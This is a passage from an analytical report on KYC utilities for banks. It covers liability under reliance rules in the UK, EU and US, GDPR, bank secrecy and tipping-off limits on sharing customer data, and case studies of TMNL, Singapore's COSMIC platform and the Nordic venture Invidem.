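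Regulation 39 of the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 lets a firm rely on another regulated firm, on an equivalent foreign one, or on an organisation whose members are such firms. The EU is about to remove that last option from its own rules. Under British company law a company's shareholders are its members, so a utility owned entirely by banks has a reasonable argument that it qualifies. The UK provision also covers checks on people who act for the customer, such as whoever signs for the pump maker.

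In return, the relying firm must obtain the information at once and arrange to receive copies of the documents immediately on request. It remains liable for any failure. The condition is stricter for outsourcing, because the arrangement itself must provide that the firm remains liable. The UK tax authority, which supervises some of the firms concerned, tells its inspectors in *ECSH33550* to find out whether a business relies on others, and reminds them that reliance does not excuse the business. ICAEW's *Changes to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Regulations 2026* (2026) reports 15 reforms that took effect on 30 June 2026. Their only change to regulation 39 was to the countries whose firms a British firm may not rely on.

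American law is more generous to the relying bank. The customer identification rule, 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6), in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, lets a bank rely on another financial institution if doing so is reasonable under the circumstances. The other institution must have a federal financial regulator and be subject to the anti-money-laundering program rules. It must also sign a contract to certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and will perform the specified parts of the relying bank's procedures.

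The rule does not state what happens if the other institution makes a mistake. When the Treasury and the banking regulators issued it in 2003, they explained in the accompanying notice that they would not hold the bank responsible for the other institution's failure if the bank's reliance was reasonable and it had obtained the contract and certifications. This is a safe harbor, which protects a firm from liability if it has met stated conditions.

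The protection covers only the customer identification program, in which a bank collects basic identity details, verifies them, and checks the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists. According to eCFR, the section relieves banks of no other duty. The customer must also have, or be opening, an account or similar relationship with the other institution. A stand-alone utility has no such relationship and normally no federal financial regulator, so a bank cannot claim the protection by relying on the utility directly. A payments start-up with only state licences would also be excluded because it has no federal financial regulator.

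A utility might still take part, because the rule lets the other institution perform the procedures through an agent. One bank could hire the utility, certify the work as its own, and let a second bank rely on it. The first bank would then answer for the utility, and would probably want to be paid for doing so.

| Rules | Could a bank rely on a bank-owned utility? | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
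| FATF Recommendation 17 | Only if it is a supervised financial institution or designated profession | The relying bank |
| EU directive, until 9 July 2027 | Possibly, as a member organisation | The relying bank |
| EU regulation, from 10 July 2027 | Only if it is itself an obliged entity | The relying bank |
| UK regulations | Possibly, if all its members are regulated firms | The relying bank |
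| US identification rule | Not directly, unless it is a federally regulated institution with its own relationship with the customer | The relying bank, unless it meets the conditions for protection |

### Why a liable bank checks again

A bank that has paid for the utility's file still has to decide whether to check it again. A second check is worth the money to the bank if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the file contains an error, d is the chance that a second check exposes it, L is what the bank expects to lose if the error stays, and c is the cost of the check. L includes any fine and the expense of reviewing old files, reduced by the chance that the supervisor never notices.

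In an invented example, a second check costs €200 and exposes half of all errors, and 2 files in 1,000 contain one. The bank breaks even when L, the loss it expects from an undetected error, is €200,000 (200 ÷ (0.002 × 0.5)). It should repeat the check only if L is higher than that, and otherwise trust the file. For risky customers with errors in 2 files out of 100, the break-even figure falls to €20,000. A bank that expects to lose €100,000 would therefore recheck its risky customers and accept the other files. If heavier penalties raised the expected loss to €500,000, it would recheck everyone, and most of the labour saving would disappear.

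So whether retained liability leads a bank to repeat a check depends on the penalty and on how much the bank trusts the utility. Some repetition is also worth paying for. If an undetected sanctioned owner would do €1 million of harm, a €200 check with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing him prevents €1,000 of harm on average. Repetition is wasteful when five banks run the same second check on the same ordinary company and all catch or miss the same error.

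Banks probably repeat more checks because of how they assign responsibility internally. Under Regulation 2024/1624, one member of a bank's management body must be responsible for ensuring compliance, and a compliance officer handles daily operations. The whole bank benefits from the savings of trusting a utility, but a scandal could end the career of whoever decided to skip the second check. These managers may reasonably be more cautious than the formula implies, especially since they cannot know L in advance.

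Uncertainty about what counts as an adequate check has a similar effect. Finanstilsynet examined Invidem's plans before the utility opened and concluded that banks could not be sure of finding all the data they needed there and would have to fill the gaps themselves. Invidem planned to validate customers' data against trusted sources, including the Danish company register. But companies enter their own details in that register, officials review only some entries by hand, and a company that disguises its owners may go unnoticed. The supervisor therefore accepted the register as a sole source only for customers who qualify for simplified due diligence.

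This could lead a bank to repeat a utility's check. If the utility has checked the owner of a higher-risk Danish company only against the register, the bank would need more evidence even if the match is accurate. If the utility recorded which sources it had consulted, the bank could at least add the missing one without starting again. A supervisor can help by stating which evidence is enough. Finanstilsynet recommends doing so as far as possible, though it would weigh the benefit against the fact that more guidance makes later supervision harder.

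Banks complain about repeated checks. The European Banking Federation asked AMLA to avoid "unnecessary re-verification" when a firm has already properly established a customer's identity. That request concerns what the rules require, so it provides little evidence about checks that banks repeat for fear of blame. The CPMI's warning about unclear reliance rules is more relevant, but it was only a prediction.

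The link between liability and repeated checks is therefore an inference from the law and from banks' incentives. A case in which a supervisor fined a bank for a utility's mistake would strengthen it, particularly if other members then began reopening files. Researchers could also ask compliance staff why they recheck. Some might name liability, but others might say that the file was out of date or that their computer systems could not read it, and changing the law would not fix either problem.

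### Indemnities and insurance

A utility can promise in its contract to repay a bank's losses caused by a wrong check. This promise, called an indemnity, needs no new legislation and gives the utility a reason to be careful. It also puts the cost on the party best placed to prevent the error, since the utility can examine a forged shareholder list once for all the banks that use it.

One mistake can bring claims from several banks at once. Suppose a utility checks 10,000 companies a year for €500 each, earning €5 million. If five banks accept the same bad file and each is fined €2 million, covering the fines would cost the utility €10 million, or two years' revenue. A utility of that size would have to cap its indemnity well below the fines, and the banks would know they weren't fully covered.

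Bank ownership changes who bears the loss but does not remove the problem. If six banks own the utility equally and it pays €6 million to one of them, each owner in effect contributes €1 million, including the bank that received the money. This is mutual insurance, which may be sensible, but it also lets a careless bank pass five-sixths of its loss to its competitors.

An indemnity covers only money. The supervisor can still restrict the bank's business or demand new managers, and in the UK a contract that tried to transfer the regulatory liability would not meet the conditions for outsourcing. A court may also refuse to let a bank recover a fine for its own breach. In the formula, an indemnity reduces L but does not bring it to zero.

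Commercial insurance could provide the capital that the utility lacks. An insurer would also want to inspect the utility's work before setting a premium, and might inspect it more often than a supervisor would. But it would face the same clustering of claims, so it would probably limit its cover. Some of the most important losses may also be uninsurable. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, forbids the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines. And an insurer would have little reason to care about a customer who launders money without causing an insured loss.

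### Licensing the utility

Governments could instead license utilities and supervise them directly. One inspection of the utility's methods would replace separate audits by five banks. In the EU, making the utility an obliged entity would also let banks rely on its checks under Regulation 2024/1624, which otherwise rules this out.

A licence alone, however, would not change who answers for a mistake. Under Article 48, the relying bank keeps ultimate responsibility even if the firm it relied on is fully regulated. A licence might still reduce repeated checks, because a bank can more easily defend its trust in a body that the state has examined, but whether to accept that defence would be up to the bank's supervisor.

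Licensing also has drawbacks. The utility would need compliance staff and capital, which favours large incumbents and makes small or experimental schemes harder to start. Banks might also read the licence as a guarantee of each file, even though the supervisor had approved only the process. And if nearly every bank came to depend on one licensed utility, the supervisor would hesitate to close it, even if its work became very bad.

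### Safe harbors

The most direct way to deal with liability is a statutory safe harbor, under which a bank that used an approved utility and met certain conditions would not be penalised if the file turned out to be wrong. This would remove the main defensive reason for a second check and let managers rely on the file without risking their careers.

The main objection to full protection is that people check less carefully when they cannot be blamed for what they miss. With full protection, L is zero in the formula, and a second check is never worth the bank's money, however doubtful the file is. In the earlier example of a lying company, three banks that accepted the utility's result all admitted the company 10 percent of the time. If each bank instead rechecks the file and independently catches half of what the utility missed, all three admit the company 1.25 percent of the time (0.1 ×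 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Full protection would bring the figure back to 10 percent. Real banks miss some of the same things, so the true difference is probably smaller.

Conditions can preserve some of the incentive. The American rule requires reliance to be reasonable under the circumstances, so a bank that ignored an obvious warning would have trouble claiming protection. A safe harbor for utilities could work the same way. It would protect a bank that relied on the utility's record of who owns the pump maker until the bank saw something that contradicted the record, such as regular payments to an unlisted person who appears to be giving the orders. The bank would still watch the account, make its own decision about risk, and answer for what only it can see, while the utility would answer for facts it can check once for every bank.

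That division fits the split between facts and judgments fairly well, but a vague condition recreates the old uncertainty. If nobody knows what a supervisor will call reasonable, a cautious bank will recheck the file. A precise condition gives more relief, but banks may complete the listed steps and stop thinking. Legislators could set precise conditions for low-risk customers and withhold protection for high-risk ones, where a second check is most valuable, but some of the most laborious duplicate checks would then remain.

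Once the bank is protected, someone else has to answer for the error. Under the American rule, the institution that did the check has a regulator and its own relationship with the customer, so the mistake may also breach its own duties. An unlicensed utility owes no comparable duty. If a government protected the banks that used one, the sanctioned owner could get five accounts with a forged shareholder list without any supervised firm having broken a rule. A safe harbor for utilities would therefore need to come with a licence and penalties large enough to influence how the utility behaves.

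Protecting a bank from liability for a utility's wrong check would take new legislation in Europe, because the 2027 regulation keeps the bank responsible whether it relies on another firm's checks or outsources them. Such protection would also fit poorly with Recommendation 17, which leaves ultimate responsibility with the institution that relies on someone else's work. Supervisors could offer partial protection without a new law by announcing that they will treat documented and tested use of a utility as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. That would lower the bank's expected loss but still give it a reason to check the customer's file when something looks wrong.

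## Sharing customer data lawfully

Suppose one of the pump maker's five banks finds out that the Luxembourg holding company forged its list of shareholders. The bank can close the account, but whether it may warn the other four depends on data-protection law, bank secrecy and the ban on tipping off a suspect. The same rules apply to sharing routine parts of the file, such as the daughter's passport, but restrict that sharing far less.

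### Whose data are personal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects natural persons. It does not cover the pump maker, so a utility can hold the company's registered number, legal form and turnover without restriction under it. But the daughter's passport and 40 percent stake, the directors' names and the first investor's 42 percent stake are personal data, which the GDPR does cover. Finanstilsynet, the Danish supervisor, points out in its AML/TEK report, from around the end of 2020, that the GDPR also covers sole traders.

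So the GDPR protects ownership information, the part of a company's file that takes banks the most work. It makes little difference that many countries record owners in a register. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down a rule that opened those registers to the general public, because it considered public access too serious an interference with the owners' privacy. Banks kept their access, since they need it for due diligence.

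The GDPR also grades personal data by sensitivity. Finanstilsynet distinguishes ordinary details, such as names, addresses and finances, from sensitive ones, such as religion or political belief, and treats information about criminal offences as a separate category. It thought the law could give banks access to home addresses in the Danish population register, but probably not to the criminal convictions register. A utility can thus store a person's address with fairly little legal risk, but it needs a much stronger legal argument to store a note that a bank once suspected her of fraud.

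### Consent, legal duty or public interest

Anyone who handles personal data needs a lawful basis. For KYC utilities, Finanstilsynet regards the customer's consent as the minimum condition for a bank to open a stored file. This gives the pump maker control over who reads about it. But the company cannot consent on its owners' behalf, and the owners' own consent is a weak basis for handling their data. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful if the bank will refuse the account without it. A person can also withdraw consent at any time. If the daughter did so, a utility with no other basis would have to stop using her passport details, while all five banks would still be legally obliged to know who she is.

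Legal duty is a much stronger basis for the banks. They must identify beneficial owners, so they don't need the daughter's permission to record her name. But each bank's duty covers only its own customers. The utility usually has no such duty, and neither does a sixth bank that has never dealt with the pump maker. Legal duty can therefore justify a bank's file and the work a utility does for that bank, but not a database of owners that any bank may search.

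Public interest looks like a broader legal basis. The EU's current anti-money-laundering directive treats processing personal data under its rules as a matter of public interest, and Finanstilsynet accepts this as a lawful basis for what Danish banks already do under national law. But Finanstilsynet concluded that any new model for exchanging data, whether among banks or between banks and a public authority, needs a clear basis in law. A warning list would therefore need one even if it would help to catch criminals.

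### Who decides how the data are used

Under the GDPR, a data controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If five banks tell the utility what to collect and it does nothing else with the data, each bank is a controller and the utility is a processor. This arrangement fits outsourcing, and it lets the utility process the data on the basis of the banks' legal duty to check their customers.

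A utility that chooses which documents to demand, sets its own retention period and sells files to new subscribers is acting as a controller, even if its contract calls it a processor. SWIFT faced this problem in 2006, when newspapers revealed that it had given the US Treasury access to payment data stored in America. SWIFT said it was only a processor for the banks, but Europe's data-protection authorities concluded that it had made too many of its own decisions to be one, and that it shared responsibility with the banks.

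A controller must have its own lawful basis, tell people that it holds their data, and answer requests to see or correct them. If the utility and the banks are joint controllers, they must agree who does what, but someone whose birth date is recorded wrongly can complain to any of them. A bank-owned utility can probably accept the processor's narrower role. That role suits a commercial vendor less well, because the vendor wants to build a file once and sell it many times.

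### Reuse, retention and transfers abroad

Someone who collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use it for another, and the directive specifically forbids commercial use of data that banks collect to prevent money laundering. If the daughter sells her stake for €20 million, the utility can't sell that information to wealth managers, even though it will learn of the sale before most of them do.

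Finanstilsynet identified a more tempting way to reuse the data, which is to look for patterns that a utility can see but no single bank can, such as a company applying to several banks at once or several companies with different banks sharing one address. It compared this with a Danish government database that links company records. Finanstilsynet thought the authority running that database could probably pass on objective facts from it, perhaps after a small change in the law, if companies knew about it. Passing on the authority's assessments of companies would be harder, because somebody would have to decide who was responsible for them and how a company could appeal.

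EU law requires banks to keep due diligence records for five years after a customer leaves, and then normally to delete the personal data. If a company leaves one bank in 2027 and another in 2030, the first must keep its records until 2032 and the second until 2035. A utility that holds a single file for both banks has to track the two dates separately, and end the first bank's access without deleting data the second still needs.

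The GDPR also restricts transfers outside the European Economic Area. A utility can send data freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has approved. For other countries, it normally needs special contract terms and has to consider whether local authorities could access the data. Letting a bank in Singapore read a file stored in Stockholm counts as a transfer even if nobody sends a copy. SWIFT's practice of granting access to a particular entity instead of a whole banking group helps control such transfers.

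### Bank secrecy and tipping off

Bank secrecy protects companies as well as people, so it covers much of the company data that the GDPR leaves out. A bank normally may not even reveal that the pump maker is its customer. The company can waive this protection, and in a utility it does so each time it lets another bank open its file.

The ban on tipping off is stricter, because the customer cannot waive it. Article 39 of the directive forbids a bank to tell the customer or any third party, including another bank, that it has reported a suspicion or that it is analysing or may analyse one. Danish law makes an exception if two banks are dealing with the same customer and the same transaction, and the bank receiving the information is subject to equivalent rules on money laundering, secrecy and data protection. If the pump maker sends €2 million from one of its banks to another, the two banks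 can discuss that payment, and Finanstilsynet saw no obvious obstacle to using a central platform to do so. But neither can warn a third bank where the company is only applying for an account. According to Finanstilsynet, a customer that one bank has dropped on suspicion of money laundering can therefore open an account at another without much trouble.

A utility that shares only facts could still accidentally reveal a suspicion. If it notifies the pump maker every time a bank opens the file, a burst of visits from one bank may lead the company to infer that an investigation has begun. The utility could delay or omit the notices, but its customers would then lose some of the control it promised them.

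Under the EU rules that apply until July 2027, the limits work out roughly as follows.

| Item about the pump maker | Main legal limit | Can another bank receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered name and number | Almost none | Yes |
| The daughter's passport and shareholding | GDPR | Yes, if it needs them for its own due diligence and the company has opened the file to it |
| Names of the company's other banks | Bank secrecy | Yes, with the company's permission |
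| One bank's risk rating | Bank secrecy, and the GDPR where the rating concerns a person | Doubtful without a specific legal basis |
| One bank's suspicion or investigation | Ban on tipping off | No, unless both banks are dealing with the same transaction |

### The Danish case for and against sharing suspicions

Finanstilsynet considered whether banks should be able to share "risk flags", the alerts that their monitoring systems raise on unusual payments. It started from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In its view, exchanging even basic customer data without consent could interfere with that right, for companies as well as people. Such an interference must have a basis in law, serve an important public aim and be proportionate. Preventing money laundering is clearly important enough, so the argument is mostly about proportionality. This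 requires that the measure can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would achieve the same result, and that the benefit is in reasonable proportion to the intrusion.

The supervisor was fairly sympathetic to sharing flags. Sharing would plainly help, because a launderer who changes banks leaves his history behind, and when he spreads his money over several banks, each sees only part of it. Banks also already record the flags, and other banks would use them for the same purpose. It is harder to say whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. Finanstilsynet had been in contact with a company that proposed to encrypt payment data so that banks could monitor them jointly without revealing their customers to one another, but it considered such technology too immature for wide use. If the technology matures, it will be harder to defend an open exchange of names as necessary.

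It also matters which flags banks share. Software raises the initial flags automatically, and many turn out to be false alarms. Politicians and their relatives may trigger more false alarms simply because banks monitor them more closely. Flags that an employee has investigated and been unable to dismiss are more reliable, but they arrive later. Finanstilsynet preferred that banks share investigated flags, arguing that sharing a flag intrudes more on the customer when the bank has checked it less. It also wanted only compliance staff to have access, and only to flags on their own bank's customers, with some way to remove a flag if the suspicion proved unfounded.

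Its main worry was blacklisting, in which banks turn a customer away because of information the customer doesn't know about and can't challenge. Danish law makes this possible because the section of the anti-money-laundering act that requires banks to investigate unusual transactions also denies people access to the personal data from those investigations. If a bank mistook a family loan for laundering and shared the flag, other banks could refuse the customer without giving her a chance to produce the loan agreement. Finanstilsynet considered this more troubling when banks share assessments as well as facts, since an assessment can be wrong even if all the facts are right.

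When banks become more cautious, an honest company can become much more likely to be refused by all of them. Suppose a bank wrongly flags a company and drops it, and the company applies to five others that can all see the flag. If each refuses independently half of the time, all five refuse in about 3 percent of cases (0.5⁵). If each refuses 90 percent of the time, all five refuse in 59 percent (0.9⁵). In practice the refusals would not be independent, because the banks would be reading the same flag, so even at the lower rate all five would refuse in more than 3 percent of cases.

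Danish consumers have a right to a basic payment account, which a bank can refuse only on limited grounds, but that right does not help a company like the pump maker. Finanstilsynet therefore wanted shared flags to inform a bank's checks but never to be the sole reason for rejecting a customer. It also argued that criminals excluded by every bank may move to the black market, where they are harder to detect. However, a rule against relying solely on a flag is hard to enforce, because a cautious bank can nearly always find a second reason to reject a customer.

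Finanstilsynet concluded that Danish banks could not generally share either kind of flag without a change to the EU directive. Sending the flags through a public authority might avoid the problem, because the directive's ban applies to banks and other obliged entities, not to authorities. The authority would then run a register of people suspected of crimes, subject to its own rules on secrecy and personal data.

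### Five Dutch banks and 27 million payments a day

Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 to monitor transactions collectively, after a feasibility study with the Dutch banking association. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) reports that the founders expected an amendment to Dutch law to permit this. They therefore set up the company before they had the legal basis for its full purpose.

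TMNL pooled payment data instead of customer files. Its software was to look for patterns visible only in the banks' combined data. It would add to each bank's own monitoring, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reports that it would start with corporate clients, which probably reduced the personal data involved but did not eliminate it. The five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

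Nearly all the payments come from people who have done nothing wrong. At that scale, software that wrongly flagged one payment in 100,000 would produce 270 false alerts a day. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected to the collection itself. When the government proposed the law, the authority warned of "unprecedented mass surveillance" and called the system a banking dragnet, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause ‘unprecedented mass surveillance’* (2022). Privacy First, a campaign group, complained that banks were already asking customers intrusive questions and refusing accounts because the checks cost too much.

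After the government revised the bill, the authority acknowledged improvements but still considered the proposal unnecessary and disproportionate, according to NL Times' *Money laundering bill would still give Dutch banks too much surveillance power* (2023). In July 2023, it explained its objections further to the finance minister in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (2023). IAPP's *Amendment to Dutch money laundering bill features further restrictions on data sharing* reports that the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, also found the safeguards inadequate, and that the drafters further restricted the data that banks could share.

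EU legislation then superseded the Dutch debate. In February 2024 the newspaper Financieel Dagblad reported that TMNL could not continue in its existing form under the new anti-money-laundering regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. By July TMNL had changed its business model and operations to fit the regulation. The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024) presents the change as welcome and says the banks look forward to a broad legal basis for cooperation. But the regulation did not allow the joint monitoring of ordinary customers' payments, which had made TMNL distinctive.

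### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore changed the law first. When the regulator, MAS, consulted on the change, the financial-industry association ASIFMA (2021) explained that under the existing system, a bank reported its suspicions to the authorities, who then asked other banks for anything more they needed. Because the banks dealt only with the authorities, they did not risk breaching customer confidentiality. They would lose that protection if they shared suspicions directly with each other.

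Singapore's Parliament dealt with this in May 2023 by passing the *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill* (2023), which added a Part 4A that expressly permits financial institutions to share certain customer information. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*, the law also protects a bank from civil liability if it disclosed the information in good faith, with reasonable care and within the set thresholds. A bank that meets these conditions is therefore not liable if its warning turns out to be mistaken.

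The platform, COSMIC, opened on 1 April 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) developed it with six commercial banks, and *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform to Strengthen the Financial System’s Defence* (2024) describes it as the first centralised platform of its kind. The banks voluntarily share information about three risks: misuse of companies and other legal persons, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows several warning signs and crosses a threshold. MAS tells the banks the signs and thresholds privately so that criminals can't design their behaviour around them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the thresholds are sensible.

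Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing* (2024) describes three ways for banks to share customer information on COSMIC, Singapore's data-sharing platform. A bank can ask another bank about a customer, send it information unprompted, or put the customer on a watchlist that alerts all participants. Banks must not rely on COSMIC alone, and should give customers a chance to explain their behaviour. They may not pass the information on, with narrow exceptions such as court orders. MAS and Singapore's financial intelligence unit can see what the banks share.

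Customers have only a limited chance to explain themselves. *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* (Devaraj and Wong, 2024) reports that MAS said it was not advisable to tell customers they were on the list. A company can therefore answer a question about an odd invoice, but it can't contest a listing it doesn't know about. Finanstilsynet was worried about a similar situation, though the thresholds and the requirement to use other sources should make it less common.

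In COSMIC's first year, participating banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports involving SGD 1.6 billion, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). They closed 1,152 accounts and put another 91 customers under closer monitoring. Sun (2026), in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, adds that the platform helped uncover two suspicious networks.

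FATF's other figures imply that Singapore received about 280,000 suspicious transaction reports over at most five years, or at least 56,000 a year on average. COSMIC's additional reports are less than 1 percent of that, but they involve an average of about SGD 3.5 million each. The 1,152 account closures are harder to interpret. FATF counts them as a success but doesn't say how many of the customers were later shown to have done anything wrong, or how many found another bank, so the closures could reflect effective policing, excessive caution or some of each.

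Suspects may also move to banks outside the scheme. Global Compliance News' *Singapore* (2021) reports that MAS planned to watch for this and to advise those banks to tighten their controls. FATF recommended expanding COSMIC, and the government has agreed to add other major banks and allow sharing in other significant cases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS intends to finish the expansion within two years, while weighing it against customer confidentiality and the risk that banks drop customers unnecessarily. Adding members would leave fewer banks for suspects to move to, but also fewer for customers whom a bank has listed by mistake.

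### Article 75 and information-sharing partnerships

Article 75 of EU Regulation 2024/1624 lets obliged entities form "partnerships for information sharing", which public authorities may also join. Members can exchange information about a customer's identity, owners, transactions and risk, as well as their own suspicions. Finanstilsynet had argued a few years earlier that only a narrow and carefully worded exception to the secrecy rules had a chance of EU approval, because several governments and the EU institutions gave data protection a high priority.

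Article 75 is narrow mainly in whom it covers. Privacy-Web summarises the rule as permitting joint monitoring only of high-risk customers, whereas the Dutch law used a different criterion that both the privacy authority and the Council of State disliked. The regulation is slightly wider. Members may share information about customers whose behaviour is associated with higher risk, customers in certain categories that call for extra checks, and customers on whom a bank needs more information to decide whether the risk is high. A bank could claim to need more information on many new customers, so the article's scope will depend heavily on how supervisors interpret that last ground.

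Before a partnership starts, its members must assess its effect on people's privacy and notify their supervisors, who check its safeguards and consult the data-protection authorities where relevant. Each bank must log what it shares and assess what it receives before acting on it. If information from the partnership contributes to a decision to refuse or drop a customer, the bank must record where that information came from. A supervisor or a court could then trace a wrongful exclusion to its source, although the customer might never learn enough to ask them to.

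As of 2026, banks can design a partnership and discuss it with supervisors, but they cannot start one under Article 75 until the regulation applies in July 2027. Until then, they remain under the directive, with its exception for a shared transaction.

It will also do little for the ordinary work of a KYC utility. The pump maker that sells to German waterworks is a low-risk customer, so its five banks will probably have no grounds to discuss the company in a partnership. But companies like this account for much of the duplicated paperwork, and a utility that handles them will still depend on outsourcing, the banks' own legal duties and the customer's permission.

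### Whether data law blocked the utilities

None of the cases here suggests that data law makes it impossible to share facts about companies. Finanstilsynet rated the legal complexity of KYC utilities as medium to high and their technical complexity as low, but still recommended supporting them. SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, built up its registry under EU data law, and Invidem opened three years after the GDPR took effect. Singapore's first banking utility stopped because of its cost.

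Projects that a bank's lawyers reject at the planning stage are rarely made public, so the evidence is incomplete. Data law also raises every utility's costs by requiring separate retention dates, contracts and access controls, and this may have caused some marginal utilities to fail. But TMNL, which wanted to combine the payments of millions of ordinary customers, is the only scheme in this report that data-sharing rules clearly forced to change course. Data law has mainly limited KYC utilities to sharing facts, which excludes the warnings that would do most against crime.

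COSMIC suggests that banks can share warnings without a KYC utility. It has no common customer file, and banks use it to exchange information only about customers who cross a threshold. The two kinds of system are better kept apart because the pump maker ought to be able to read its KYC file, correct it and decide which banks can open it, while a warning about the company has to stay hidden from it, at least during an investigation. If one body did both jobs in a single database, its staff would have to decide what to leave out whenever a customer asked to see its file, and a conspicuous omission could tip off a suspect.

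## Agreeing one standard across banks and countries: the Nordic venture Invidem

Even if a KYC file holds only facts, banks must still agree on which facts to include. The twelve banks behind SWIFT's registry agreed on a list for customers that were themselves banks. Six Nordic banks then tried to do the same for ordinary companies in several countries, through a joint company called Invidem. Invidem opened in September 2021, three years after the first plans, and by the end of 2023 at least one of the six banks had written its stake down to zero.

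### Scandals and repeated questions

The project began in 2018, during a series of money-laundering scandals. That September, Danske Bank reported that about €200 billion had passed through its small Estonian branch for foreign customers, and that it considered much of this suspicious. The Danish supervisor had given the bank eight reprimands, according to PYMNTS's *Nordic Banks Collaborate To Improve AML, KYC*, and Swedish regulators had fined Nordea and Handelsbanken for lax controls.

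*Nordic banks collaborate to offer KYC services* (2019), a note by the law firm Willkie, describes the venture as largely a response to these cases. The timing only partly supports this. A banker quoted by PYMNTS said the banks had been discussing standardised processes for some time, and Swedbank joined in August 2018, six months before Sweden's supervisor began investigating it. The founders also planned to cover large and medium-sized Nordic companies, whereas Danske's trouble in Estonia came from foreign companies with hidden owners, so better files on the venture's customers would not have helped there.

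The scandals probably mattered more because they led banks to ask all their customers more questions. An S&P Global article that BIIA republished reports that Nordic companies were receiving more, and more complicated, requests for information. It cites a survey in which some corporate treasurers said the paperwork occupied up to three full-time employees. Finanstilsynet, the Danish supervisor, knew of larger companies with ten or more people updating such data for their banks and other financial counterparties. By November 2019, Danish banks themselves employed 4,300 people mainly on anti-money-laundering work and compliance, at about 3.4 billion kroner a year in wages.

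Danish politicians also wanted a shared system. In March 2019, the government and a broad majority in parliament agreed on a plan against financial crime, under which Finanstilsynet would support the banks' work on common infrastructure. Invidem therefore started with committed owners, customers who wanted the service and a sympathetic supervisor in at least one country.

### Merger clearance and six equal owners

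The six banks needed approval under EU merger law because they would control the new company jointly. They notified the European Commission of the plan on 17 May 2019, and the Commission cleared it on 13 June. According to the Commission's *Case M.8934* (2019), the plan qualified for the simplified procedure under a provision for joint ventures with little or no business in the European Economic Area. The decision is four short paragraphs long and does not analyse how the banks would share data.

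The clearance allowed the banks to own a company together, but the ordinary competition rules still governed what rivals could learn from one another through it. Marit Bø Bornstein, who became Invidem's chief executive in March 2020, said these rules and data-protection law limited the company to data with no competitive value. For example, if a bank could see that two rivals had just opened the pump maker's file, it might guess that the pump maker was looking for a loan. Bornstein also ruled out risk assessments, telling S&P Global, "We are just presenting facts about a company".

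The six banks announced Invidem on 5 July 2019, with equal investments from each and a first commercial launch planned for 2020. The company was to be independent so that other banks could buy its services. Bornstein later mentioned insurers and law firms as possible buyers, and said the checks might extend to private banking customers.

### Which facts go in the file

The founders agreed on a common standard with more than 200 data points. Bornstein said this was difficult because the four Nordic countries interpreted the rules differently and every bank asked its questions in its own way. Six banks working in four countries could in principle produce 24 questionnaires.

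A common standard can include either just the questions that all banks ask or every question that any bank asks. Suppose banks in four countries all need the same 150 facts, and each country requires another 15 that the others don't. If the standard includes only the common questions, the file has 150 fields, and a company with a bank in every country has to answer the other 60 questions separately. If it includes every question, the file has 210 fields, and a company that banks only in Sweden has to fill in 45 that its banks don't need. Some of those would be personal details about owners, which data-protection law discourages collecting without a use for them.

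Invidem seems to have stayed closer to the common core. Finanstilsynet described Invidem's first version as a minimum that the company might extend later. The supervisor expected that, unless countries harmonised their rules, the stored data would remain a kind of minimum package that banks in some countries would have to supplement to comply with national law.

The hardest fields looked like facts but depended on a legal definition. Finanstilsynet named two of them, the beneficial owner and the parent company. The EU directive gives no single clear definition of a beneficial owner, and countries may add stricter rules. The directive treats a shareholding of more than 25 percent as a sign of ownership. For indirect owners, it refers to shares held by a company that a person controls. A bank that follows this wording asks whether the investor controls the holding company and, if he does, counts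 all its shares as his. A bank that multiplies the percentages, as in the pump maker's case, can reach a different result.

The table applies both methods to some invented shareholdings, assuming that control means owning more than half.

| Investor's share of the holding company | Holding company's share of the customer | Multiplying the shares | Asking who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 42%: beneficial owner | 60%: beneficial owner |
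| 70% | 30% | 21%: not a beneficial owner | 30%: beneficial owner |
| 45% | 60% | 27%: beneficial owner | No control: not a beneficial owner |

In the second and third rows, two careful banks with the same documents would name different owners, so a utility with one field for "beneficial owners" would be wrong for one of them. The utility could instead record every shareholding in the chain and let each bank apply its own country's rule. The file would then be usable everywhere, but the banks would have to do some of the work they were paying to avoid.

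Defining a parent company raises a similar problem. If a company owns 45 percent of another and can appoint most of its board, it might count as the parent under one country's rules but not another's. The definition affects which group the customer belongs to, and so which other companies the bank has to look at.

### How a file moved through the service

After a company agreed to let its banks use its file, Invidem checked the company's answers against outside sources and passed them to the banks. Invidem bought the main parts of its system instead of building them. BIIA's *Invidem partners with Encompass and iMeta Technologies* reports that Encompass supplied the automated data gathering and iMeta the core software for managing the files.

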